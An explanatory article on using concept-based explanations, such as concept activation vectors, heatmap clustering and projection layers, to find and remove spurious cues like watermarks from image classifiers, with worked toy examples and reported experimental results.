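# Using concept-based explanations to change a model

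## From explaining a model by concepts to changing it

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms that people use, such as "stripes", "watermark" or "flattery", instead of pixels or single neurons. Researchers first developed these explanations to understand trained networks. Some now also use them to change networks, usually so that a network stops relying on a misleading cue and keeps working on data unlike its training data.

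One such cue is a line of text in the corner of a photograph. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with classes such as "person", "train", "car" and "horse". One was a deep neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both had excellent test scores. The researchers computed heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a decision. For the neural network, the marked pixels lay on the horse and its rider, but for the Fisher vector classifier they lay mostly on a source tag, in effect a watermark, in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply weakened the evidence for "horse",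 and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The neural network had its own fault, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the image borders. The researchers overlooked this when they checked the heatmaps by hand, and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into clusters. Such problems are not limited to PASCAL VOC. *Mark My Words* (2023) discusses a link between watermarks in Chinese characters and the class "carton" in ImageNet, the dataset on which many vision models are first trained.

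The heatmaps located the fault and led to the Ferrari experiment that confirmed it, but they did not fix it. After the analysis, the Fisher vector classifier still classified a tagged car as a horse, and it would continue to do so until someone changed the classifier or its training data.

### Concepts as directions in a network

A concept is a property of an input that people can name, such as "striped" or "has a watermark". In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) similarly define a concept as a notion that one can describe in natural language. They note that other authors count only properties that matter for the model's decisions. The broader definition is better suited to repairing a model, because one can name a concept first and then check whether the model uses it.

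A heatmap shows which pixels mattered to a model's output, but a person has to identify the feature in them. This is easy for a tag in a corner, but much harder for a colour cast or a background texture, which cover the same pixels as other features. Concept-based methods therefore use the network's internal activations. For an input $x$, each layer $l$ produces a list of numbers $f_l(x)$, called its activations or the intermediate representation of $x$ at that layer. The remaining layers turn these activations into a score $h(f_l(x))$ for each class.

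*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find a named concept in such a list. An analyst collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs. The analyst then trains a simple linear classifier to tell apart the network's activations for the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the vector at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The analyst can choose a concept that isn't one of the network's own classes and use photographs from outside its training data. In one test, 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough.

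With a CAV $v_C$ of length 1 one can measure concept sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when the activations move a little in the concept's direction:

$$S_C(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, multiplied by the CAV.

A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. Suppose that a layer has only two activations, (shape, watermark). The first is 1 if the object has the shape typical of class A and −1 if it has the shape typical of class B. The second is 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 if it has none. The output is

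$$1 \times \text{shape} + 2 \times \text{watermark}$$

and a positive output means class A. If one compares images of the same class with and without a watermark, only the second number differs, so the watermark's CAV is (0, 1). The gradient is (1, 2) everywhere. The sensitivity to the watermark is therefore 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, and the sensitivity to shape, whose direction is (1, 0), is 1. A small step towards "watermark" moves the output twice as far as an equal step towards "shape".

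In a real network, the gradient differs from input to input, so the sensitivity does too, and no single activation is labelled "watermark". Kim and colleagues score a concept for a whole class by the fraction of the class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive. This score ignores how large the sensitivity is, so shape and watermark would both get the top score of 1 in the two-number classifier, even though one counts twice as much as the other. Anyone who wants to reduce a network's reliance on a concept therefore needs the sensitivity itself.

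The method can also mislead, because any set of images yields a CAV, even a random one. Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keeping the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. They rejected, for instance, a CAV for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

Kim and colleagues tested whether concept scores reflect what a network uses. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, varying how often the caption named the right class. They then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy each network lost. For cabs and cucumbers, the concept scores closely matched the result. Fifty people who saw heatmaps of the same networks picked the more important concept, image or caption, only 52% of the time, where guessing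 gives 50%. The experiment is small and its captions are artificial, but it has an independent measure of the right answer, which tests of explanations usually lack.

Unlike a CAV, a sparse autoencoder does not require somebody to think of the concept first. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, each with its own direction in the layer. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active on any input. People or language models then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece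 of a word). Some features corresponded to concepts such as sycophancy, and changing their strength changed the model's text accordingly. However, about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that without proper constraints features may duplicate or absorb one another. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the technique is better at discovering concepts nobody had thought of than at acting on known concepts, where prompting or a plain linear classifier has often done better.

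### Spurious concepts and group accuracy

The watermark in the two-number classifier is a spurious concept because it predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. To measure the damage, we sort the examples into groups by class and by whether the spurious concept is present. Two classes and one watermark make four groups. Suppose 98% of class A images and 2% of class B images have the watermark. A thousand images then give the following results.

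| Group | Images | Activations | Output | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with watermark | 490 | (1, 1) | 3 | A | 100% |
| A without watermark | 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | A | 100% |
| B with watermark | 10 | (−1, 1) | 1 | A | 0% |
| B without watermark | 490 | (−1, 0) | −1 | B | 100% |

The classifier gets 990 of 1,000 images right, an overall accuracy of 99%. The average group accuracy, the mean of the four group figures, is 75%. The worst group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%, so a user whose class B photographs all carry a watermark would get a wrong answer for every one of them.

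Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built the same imbalance into real photographs. They added a watermark to celebrity portraits, mostly opaque on smiling faces and mostly faint on the others, and trained a network to recognise smiles. It reached 94.0% accuracy on validation images with the same bias, but on a test set with four equal groups its accuracy averaged 51.3%, barely above guessing, and fell to 7.3% in the worst group. A network for detecting cancer in tissue images did about as badly when the colour cast of slides from two hospitals correlated with the diagnosis. Its accuracy was 99.0% on validation images, but averaged 55.3% across the test groups and was 9.2% in the worst.

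Delzer and Bender deliberately made these conditions harsh, with 800 training images and only eight in each rare group. The gap is smaller with more data, but it persists. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested a network on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water. It had 4,795 training images, 56 of them in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Standard training gave 97.3% accuracy averaged over all images and 60.0% in the worst group. On the training images the network was almost perfect in every group, so the weakness appeared only on new photographs.

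A network can also rely on a watermark while its accuracy stays high. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports on networks trained to tell zebras from horses with different shares of watermarked images. At a share of 25%, the watermark already ranked between second and third, on average, among twelve image segments by influence on the output, but accuracy shifted by only 3.6%. At the extreme, accuracy shifted by 50%, and the network classified every image as "zebra" or "horse" according to whether it had a watermark.

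Another limitation of group accuracies is that someone must name the spurious concept and label which examples have it before computing them, though an explanation can supply the name.

### What it means to change the model

Kim and colleagues say their method works "without any retraining or modification" of the model, but their medical example shows why a user may want to modify it. They examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. For level 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level, and it often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. The method had identified a plausible cause of the error in terms she could use, but it gave her no way to correct it.

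Larger models can also need correcting. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that reliance on wrong cues is widespread in models that learn without labels. Many foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks) are built on this type of training. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point to foundation models for pathology that encode differences between scanners and laboratories, and conclude that neither scale nor training without labels solves the problem by itself.

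*A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) separates concept-based methods that aim to improve interpretability from those that aim to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on data unlike the training data. It places most existing work in the first category, including concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and compute the answer from them. Correcting a watermark classifier belongs in the second. Gupta and Narayanan also hold that methods for generalisation automatically improve interpretability. This seems too strong, because a network that has learned to ignore watermarks is otherwise as hard to interpret as before.

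Lee and colleagues name three options for where to make the change: better training data, a better architecture, and direct modification of the intermediate representations. In the two-number classifier, one could add many watermarked images of class B to the training data and train again, build the classifier so that it has to answer from shape alone, or set the watermark activation to 0 before computing the output. A fourth possibility is to change the weights directly, by lowering the 2 in front of "watermark". Lee and colleagues have no separate heading for this, and they discuss retraining with a penalty on concept sensitivity alongside modified representations.

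Lee and colleagues see the most promise in modifying representations, which they call concept control. If each concept has a direction, one can increase or decrease it like a coordinate, even when the concept never appears among the outputs, such as skin colour in a fairness check. Their argument comes from a review of the field, not from a trial of the alternatives, and in Delzer and Bender's later tests, the method that most consistently did best was one that changes the training data instead. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that concepts depend on one another, so replacing "round" with "rectangular" throughout a network would disturb "wheel" and "car" too.

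"Concept control" covers two operations that differ in how long they last. An intervention on a prediction changes a concept's value for one input without changing the model. For example, a class B image with a watermark has activations (−1, 1) and an output of 1, which wrongly means class A. If a person sets the watermark value to 0, the output becomes −1, which is correct, but the model will still misclassify the next watermarked image of class B. A model edit affects every later prediction to which it applies. Setting the watermark's weight to 0 is an edit, and so is adding a permanent step that zeroes the watermark activation for every image. Either edit brings all four groups in the table to 100%.

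The intervention and that extra step use the same arithmetic but require different things of the explanation. A person who intervenes can look at the image to check that it has a watermark. An edit also acts on images that nobody will look at, so if the CAV points partly towards shape, the edit removes some of the shape information from all of them.

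## Finding the concept to change

Identifying the concept to change takes two steps. First, someone has to discover that the network uses a cue and sort out which images contain it. Then they have to use those images to find a direction in the activations that represents the cue and little else. Mistakes in either step limit how good the edit can be, and the usual accuracy figures may not reveal them.

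### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) exposed the blue aeroplane borders in PASCAL VOC. If a network recognises some horses by their shape and others by a source tag, it should produce two kinds of heatmap, which SpRAy can separate without anyone having to look through thousands of them.

SpRAy starts by computing a relevance map (a heatmap) for every image of a class, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the network from the output score. It divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score has been distributed over the pixels. The propagation can also stop at an intermediate layer, where a cue such as a colour cast may have its own activations.

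Next, the program builds a similarity graph. Every map $h_i$ becomes a node, and the program links it to its nearest neighbours with a strength that falls as the maps become less alike:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Maps that are not neighbours get a strength of 0, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the strength falls.

The third step is spectral clustering. Let $S$ be the table of all link strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each node's total link strength. The program computes $L = I - D^{-1}S$ and takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. If the graph consisted of two pieces with no link between them, two eigenvalues would be 0, and their eigenvectors would be constant on each piece, which would show which maps belong together. Real graphs have a few weak links between the pieces, but their eigenvectors come close to this pattern.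 Each map gets one number from each eigenvector. A clustering algorithm can group the maps by these numbers, or a person can draw the groups by hand on a two-dimensional plot.

This computation doesn't separate valid strategies from spurious ones, so a person has to judge each cluster. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white. The zeros fall into two clusters, and the network recognises those in one cluster by colour instead of shape. A person who knows that colour should not matter marks that cluster as spurious. Every image in it then gets the label "has the cue", which is combined with the class to form the group labels that many correction methods need.

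Inspecting the eigenvalues class by class was enough for PASCAL VOC, but ImageNet has too many classes for a person to do this. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore added a score that ranks the classes. They cluster each class in several ways, measure how cleanly the clusters separate, and average the results. A person can then inspect the classes with the highest scores first. A high score doesn't prove that an unusual cluster is a fault, since the class may simply contain two kinds of object.

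### Where SpRAy gave no usable labels

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets whose spurious concepts they already knew. In the symmetric versions, the spurious concept accompanies 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric versions, it accompanies 50% and 2%. The table gives the share of correct labels in the worst of the four groups that SpRAy produced.

| Dataset | Spurious concept | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
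|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic images) | background brightness | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| CelebA Smiling | opacity of a watermark | 20.0% | no usable labels |
| CelebA Blond | gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | colour cast | no usable labels for one class | 64.5% |
| Follicles (one natural version) | size of the follicle | 63.4% | – |

The 20% figure is for unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark. There were ten such images, but SpRAy put 30 in the group, and only six of those belonged there. The other labels for the same dataset were mostly right, so an overall accuracy would have hidden this failure, even though the group is one of the most important for the correction.

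Part of the trouble is that gender in a portrait is a complex cue, a mixture of beard, hairstyle, make-up and chin shape, and the heatmaps for it do not form a tidy cluster. The watermark result is more surprising, because a source tag was the original example of what SpRAy could find. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas the watermark here varied only in opacity. The rare groups were also tiny, and Delzer and Bender suspect that the few images in them were too varied to share a pattern.

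Small samples also contain accidental cues. Some Camelyon17 images have a black bar, and in the symmetric version all of these happened to fall into one class. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped portraits by background colour.

Even the successes took a lot of help. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. The choice of layer mattered most. An intermediate layer worked best for background brightness, while the other usable results mostly came from the last layers before the output. How clear a heatmap looked was no guide to how good its clusters would be. Delzer and Bender also knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that a practitioner without this knowledge would have arrived at the same labels. Errors in SpRAy's labels carried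 over to the corrections, which usually worked less well than those made with the true labels.

### Asking which concept would have corrected a mistake

Another way to find the concept is to start from a misclassified image. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) look for the concepts whose addition or removal would have made the model answer correctly. They alter the model's activations only along the directions of named concepts, whereas an ordinary counterfactual alters the input's pixels.

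The method needs a bank of concepts prepared in advance. For photographs, Abid and colleagues defined 170, including objects, settings such as "snow", textures, and image qualities such as "blurriness". They trained a CAV for each on about 100 images with the concept and 100 without, and kept the 168 whose classifiers reached at least 70% accuracy on held-out images. They then scaled each CAV so that one unit of it, $\tilde v_i$, equals the largest amount of the concept in the images used to learn it. For a misclassified image $x$ with correct class $y$, the program searches for weights $w_i$ that minimise

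$$\mathcal{L}\Big(y,\; h\big(f_l(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde v_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2$$

The first term is small when the model gives the correct answer for the altered activations. The other two keep the weights small and most of them at or near 0, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. The search is also not allowed to add a concept that the image already has, remove one that is absent, or go beyond the amounts seen in the data.

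The two-number classifier shows why the limits matter. A class B image with a watermark has activations (−1, 1) and is misclassified as A. Without limits, the search could correct the error by lowering the shape value to −3, a shape that no object has. The limits keep the shape value at −1 because the shape typical of class A is already absent. The search can then only remove the watermark, which correctly identifies the watermark as the cause of the error.

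To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 image classifiers, each with a planted fault. In one, every training picture of a dog had snow in it. For each classifier, they then collected up to 50 misclassified pictures of the animal without the concept it had been paired with in training, and checked whether that planted concept was among the top three in the explanation. It was among the top three in 95% of cases on average, compared with 2% for a random choice and 4% for the same search on a classifier without the fault. Testing one concept at a time did nearly as well, at 91%. Ranking by plain concept sensitivity found the planted concept in 0.3% of cases, though Abid and colleagues note that sensitivity was not designed to explain single inputs.

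These were favourable conditions, since in the main test every training image of the affected class had the planted concept, and the concept was in the bank. Conditions were less favourable in the medical cases. A network for detecting collapsed lungs was trained only on frontal X-rays. For all 150 misclassified side views from another hospital, removing the concept "lateral view" would have helped most. A network for skin conditions was trained on 259 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. In 23 of 24 mistakes on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the largest negative scores. Here the concept points to a gap in the training data, and since a patient's skin type can't be changed, the sensible repair is to collect more pictures of dark skin.

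### Reading spurious concepts from the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, need neither a bank of concepts nor a list of mistakes. They work with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce part of the network's computation, the blocks that process each patch separately, from a similar list of features. Each feature reads from one layer along one direction and writes to that layer and later ones along others. After training, these directions no longer change, so one can compute how strongly feature $s$ feeds feature $t$ without running any image through the network:

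$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum is the total output of $s$ to the layers between the two features, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the direction that $t$ reads. Chen and colleagues call the features and their connections a concept circuit.

To find spurious concepts for a class, the program first picks the feature with the most influence on the class's score. It then looks for features that feed strongly into that one but are rarely active with it on pictures of the class. For example, a freight car always has wheels but only sometimes has graffiti, so a strong connection from "graffiti" is suspicious. Chen and colleagues count joint activity on pictures from three datasets to avoid the bias of a single one. For the two classes they show, the method picked out "graffiti" for "freight car" and "bird feeder" for "hummingbird",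 both of which earlier work had found by other means.

There is some evidence that strong connections affect the network's predictions. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly connected concepts of a class with their average values, the accuracy of the image model CLIP over 50 ImageNet classes fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts did not lower it. For this test they multiplied each weight by how often the two features are active together, because raw weights can be large between unrelated features that are rarely active together. But a large weight with little joint activity is also the sign used to find spurious concepts, so a candidate found this way needs a separate check that removing the concept lowers the class score.

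The rule also depends heavily on the reference pictures. In the watermark table of the previous section, 98% of class A images have the watermark. If those images were the reference pictures, a watermark feature would be active on almost all of them and have a strong connection, so the rule would classify it as a causal concept. Only class A pictures from outside this set, without watermarks, would show that it is spurious.

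### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations may miss the spurious cues nobody suspects, which are the ones users most need to know about. This is clearly true of concept tests with CAVs. Anders and colleagues make the more general point that such tests measure only features someone chose beforehand, and that a person who reads heatmaps one by one needs a keen eye and knowledge of the field.

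The discovery methods do better, though not reliably. SpRAy found the aeroplane borders, and later the black bar and the background colours, though nobody had planted any of them. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the last two, so they could not measure how much the networks relied on them. But in the same Camelyon17 experiment, the black bar kept SpRAy from finding the colour cast. A user who didn't know about the colour cast could have fixed only the bar, leaving a network that still diagnosed cancer by the hospital's dye.

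Conceptual counterfactuals can identify an unexpected concept only if it is in the bank. When the spurious concept was missing, Abid and colleagues found that the method ranked similar concepts, or ones that often occur alongside it, highest, which is a useful hint if someone follows it up. The method also needs mistakes to work on, and a cue that holds for every available image causes none. Concept circuits have no such bank, and Chen and colleagues describe their method as the first, to their knowledge, to look for spurious correlations without domain knowledge. SpRAy's discovery of the aeroplane borders makes that claim doubtful, and people still have to interpret the features that the program flags. More importantly, the two examples that Chen and colleagues published are cues that were already known. A blind trial, in which one team plants cues and another looks for them without being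 told what they are, would answer the objection convincingly.

### Two ways to compute the direction

Once the cue has been found and the images labelled correctly, the next task is to turn the labels into a CAV. The standard method trains a linear classifier and uses its weights as the direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that this can give the wrong direction, because the weights that best detect a concept may not match how the activations move when the concept appears.

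A case with two activations makes the difference clear. Let $q$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let $n$ be noise that has nothing to do with $q$. The layer computes

$$a_1 = q + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

When the concept appears, $a_1$ rises by 1 and $a_2$ stays the same, so the network expresses the concept along (1, 0). A classifier that used only $a_1$ would make errors because of the noise. Subtracting $a_2$ avoids these errors, since $a_1 - a_2 = q$ exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from (1, 0). The second weight cancels the noise and has nothing to do with the concept.

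The alternative, which Pahde and colleagues call a pattern CAV, is the covariance of each activation with the concept label, divided by the variance of the label:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}$$

Here the covariance of $a_1$ with $q$ equals the variance of $q$, and the covariance of $a_2$ with $q$ is 0, so the formula gives the correct result, (1, 0). For a yes-or-no label, the formula reduces to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

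The error matters when someone uses the direction. Suppose the rest of the network computes $a_1 + a_2$. Adding the concept raises this output by 1, and the pattern CAV gives a sensitivity of 1. The classifier's CAV, (1, −1), gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the network appears not to use the concept. Removing the component along (1, −1) from the activations would not change the output.

Pahde and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They added timestamps to skin images, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and used synthetic birds with exchangeable parts. They could produce the same image with and without the concept, so they knew how the concept changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern CAV was closer to the true change than the classifier's CAV. The classifier's CAV was better at telling which images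 had the concept, so Pahde and colleagues still recommend it for tasks that only require detection.

Another weakness of classifier CAVs is that they depend on the scale of the activations. If one activation has values a thousand times larger than the others, the classifier needs only a tiny weight on it, so the CAV barely points along that activation even if the activation carries the concept. Rescaling the activations beforehand helps, but Pahde and colleagues say people often skip this step.

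### Accurate probes that follow the wrong feature

The noise in the worked case was independent of the concept, but in ordinary photographs it seldom is. Cars appear with roads, boats with water and horses with grass, so a linear classifier for "car" (usually called a probe) can score well by detecting roads.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much a probe relies on cues other than the object it is meant to detect. Using ResNet50, a standard image network, they trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of object, on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran each probe on further images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it. For "horse", these would be pictures where you might expect to see a horse. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without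 the object, so it never saw a labelled horse. Both probes then had to detect real horses in the same balanced test set.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, where chance is 50%. The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. Some of the false positives may have contained the object without a label, which would make the second probe look better than it should. Even so, the result casts doubt on using accuracy to decide whether a CAV is sound. Abid and colleagues kept every concept whose classifier reached 70%, a threshold the average false-positive probe would have met.

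A second test replaced the background of each test image with a random picture that lacked the object. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, though part of the drop may be because cut-and-paste images are unnatural. Probes trained with outlines of the object, so that they respond where it is, fell only from 63% to 59%. They were the least accurate probes on the original images but the most accurate on the altered ones, which suggests that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy came from the background.

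Pattern CAVs did not solve this problem. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 54%, slightly below that of the classifiers. The worked case explains why this result differs from that of Pahde and colleagues. Suppose $n$ stands for "road" and tends to be larger when there is a car. With $c = \operatorname{cov}(n, q)/\operatorname{var}(q)$, the pattern CAV becomes $(1 + c,\; c)$, which points partly towards roads. A timestamp that researchers add themselves does not naturally occur with any other concept, so $c$ is close to 0 and the pattern CAV is accurate. More photographs of the same kind do not help the pattern CAV, because averaging preserves the correlation. A classifier can learn from the occasional photograph of a car on a beach, and in the experiments of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues its accuracy kept improving with more data while that of the pattern CAV did not.

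There are several partial remedies. One is to add false positives to the images without the concept, so that the probe has to rely on something better than the road. Another is to subtract the false-positive direction from the CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried this subtraction for "car", and roads and plants were much fainter in pictures synthesised to match the new direction. They also recommend maps that show which parts of an image a CAV responds to. For "building", such a map showed a response to the upper corners of the picture, probably as a sign of sky. Their other visualisations had not shown this response.

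They suggest that pattern CAVs may still suit the removal of biases, because these CAVs capture everything that correlates with the unwanted concept. This works if the correlated concepts are also unwanted. But if $q$ is a watermark and $n$ is the shape of a horse, removing $(1 + c,\; c)$ also removes some of the shape. Delzer and Bender avoid the most obvious form of this problem by computing the CAV from images of a single class. Among horses alone, the horse shape is present with and without the watermark, so $c$ falls towards 0.

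## Removing a concept from the intermediate representations

Once a concept's direction is known, the most direct edit is to subtract the activations' component along that direction before passing them to the remaining layers. This doesn't require changing the network's weights, but it may also remove other information that lies along the same direction.

### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues extended their search for spurious concepts into a repair procedure, which they call Class Artifact Compensation ("artifact" is their word for a spurious concept). They first use SpRAy to find the artifact and label the images that contain it. They then pick a layer $l$ and train a CAV there on images of one class, with and without the artifact. Scaled to length 1, this is the direction $v$. Finally, they insert a new layer directly after layer $l$. In the projective version of the method,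 the new layer computes

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations of layer $l$, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the artifact. The first term removes the component of $a$ along $v$, and the second adds back the average amount in clean images. The new layer therefore gives every image the same amount of the artifact and leaves the part of $a$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Only the CAV needs training, and Delzer and Bender included the method in their comparison partly because it takes so little computation.

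The formula depends on the assumptions that the network represents all other concepts at right angles to $v$ and that clean images extend nearly the same distance along $v$. If both are true, a clean image passes through the new layer almost unchanged.

The augmentative version uses the same formula to add the artifact, with $z$ as the average activation of images that have it. If every training image has a watermark, the watermark no longer predicts the class, and the network has to rely on other features. In practice, Anders and colleagues add the artifact to randomly chosen images of all classes, which also weakens its link to any one class. This does not correct the network until they fine-tune the layers after $l$ (train them further) on the altered activations. They freeze layer $l$ and all earlier layers because $v$ describes the artifact only in the activations that layer $l$ produces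 now. If the earlier layers changed, the artifact might move to another direction, and the new layer would be adding something else.

Fine-tuning takes time, but adding an artifact to an image is often easier than removing one. For example, pasting an opaque watermark onto a clean image is much easier than reconstructing the pixels that a watermark covers.

### How a wrong direction damages the model

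The two-number classifier, whose output is shape + 2 × watermark, illustrates the projection. Suppose the watermark activation increases with the watermark's prominence, and a class B image with a very prominent watermark has activations (−1, 3). The output is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so the classifier wrongly predicts A. If half the clean images belong to each class, their average activation is (0, 0), so $z$ is at the origin and the second term of the formula is zero.

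With the correct direction, $v = (0, 1)$, the image has a component of 3 along $v$. Subtracting $3v$ leaves (−1, 0), which gives an output of −1 and the correct answer.

Now suppose that the CAV points partly towards shape, at $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, about 37 degrees from the correct direction. The image extends 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 1.8 units along this direction. Subtracting 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44) leaves (−2.08, 1.56), with an output of 1.04. The answer is still wrong. Clean images fare even worse:

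| Image | Activations | Original output | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, prominent watermark | (−1, 3) | 5 | −1 | 1.04 |
| B, no watermark | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0.32 |
| A, no watermark | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −0.32 |

The classifier used to get both clean images right and now gets both wrong. This is because removing $v$ from the activations has the same effect as removing it from the output weights (1, 2), which leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The weight on shape is now negative, so an object shaped like class A counts as evidence for class B. The weight on the watermark has fallen from 2 to 0.24, so anyone who measured only the sensitivity to watermarks would think the edit had largely worked.

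### The ImageNet experiments of 2020

Anders and colleagues tested both versions on VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet, using 100 of its classes. The artifacts included a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes and the mannequin heads that often appear in pictures of the class "stole" (a kind of shawl). For the augmentative version, they added the artifact's direction to the activations of about half the training images and fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The corrected network was as accurate on ordinary validation images as a network fine-tuned without the artifact. When they added the direction to every validation image, the corrected network was far more accurate than the other for all four artifacts they examined.

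The projective version also did well when they added the direction to every image. At an intermediate layer, adding the mannequin-head direction lowered the correct class's average score from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is the largest score for an image. After the projection, the scores were 0.87 and 0.11.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the projection removes whatever the test adds along $v$, regardless of whether $v$ represents a mannequin head. An experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows the problem. Colourful plasters appear only next to harmless moles in that dataset, so adding their direction should raise a network's probability of "mole". A direction computed at the input layer instead lowered the average probability from 0.51 to 0.00. It clearly did not represent the plasters, yet the projection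 still brought the probability of the correct class from 0.38 back up to 0.83, compared with 0.97 originally.

Anders and colleagues were aware of this and also compared heatmaps from before and after the edit. After an edit at a late layer, the skin network relied less on the plasters and more on the moles. A late layer also worked best for the mannequin heads, while simple artifacts with a fixed position, such as the bicycle border, were easier to remove at earlier layers. For the rounded corners in pictures of stoles, the choice of layer also affected what the projection removed. All the pictures with these corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples could not be used to separate the corners from the stole. At an earlier layer the projection correctly removed the corners, but at the late layer it mostly reduced the network's reliance on the stole.

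A network that classified faces by gender relied on shirt collars to identify men. Anders and colleagues computed the collar's direction from pictures of men with and without collars. Projecting out this direction reduced the network's reliance on both collars and visible ears in pictures of men. It did not reliably do so in pictures of women, and in one example the collar became more important. Using images of a single class keeps that class's own features out of the CAV, but the resulting direction may not fit the other classes, where the spurious concept causes errors.

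Anders and colleagues did not expect the projective version to make a network more accurate on new kinds of data, because the network does not learn better features. They recommended it mainly for estimating how well a network would do without the artifact. The two-number classifier improved only because it already had a sensible weight on shape. A network that learned little besides the watermark has little else to base its predictions on when the watermark is gone.

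### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Projecting out a single direction often leaves enough information for a new classifier to detect the concept. Language model researchers have therefore pursued a stricter goal called linear concept erasure. They try to change the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that always gives the same answer.

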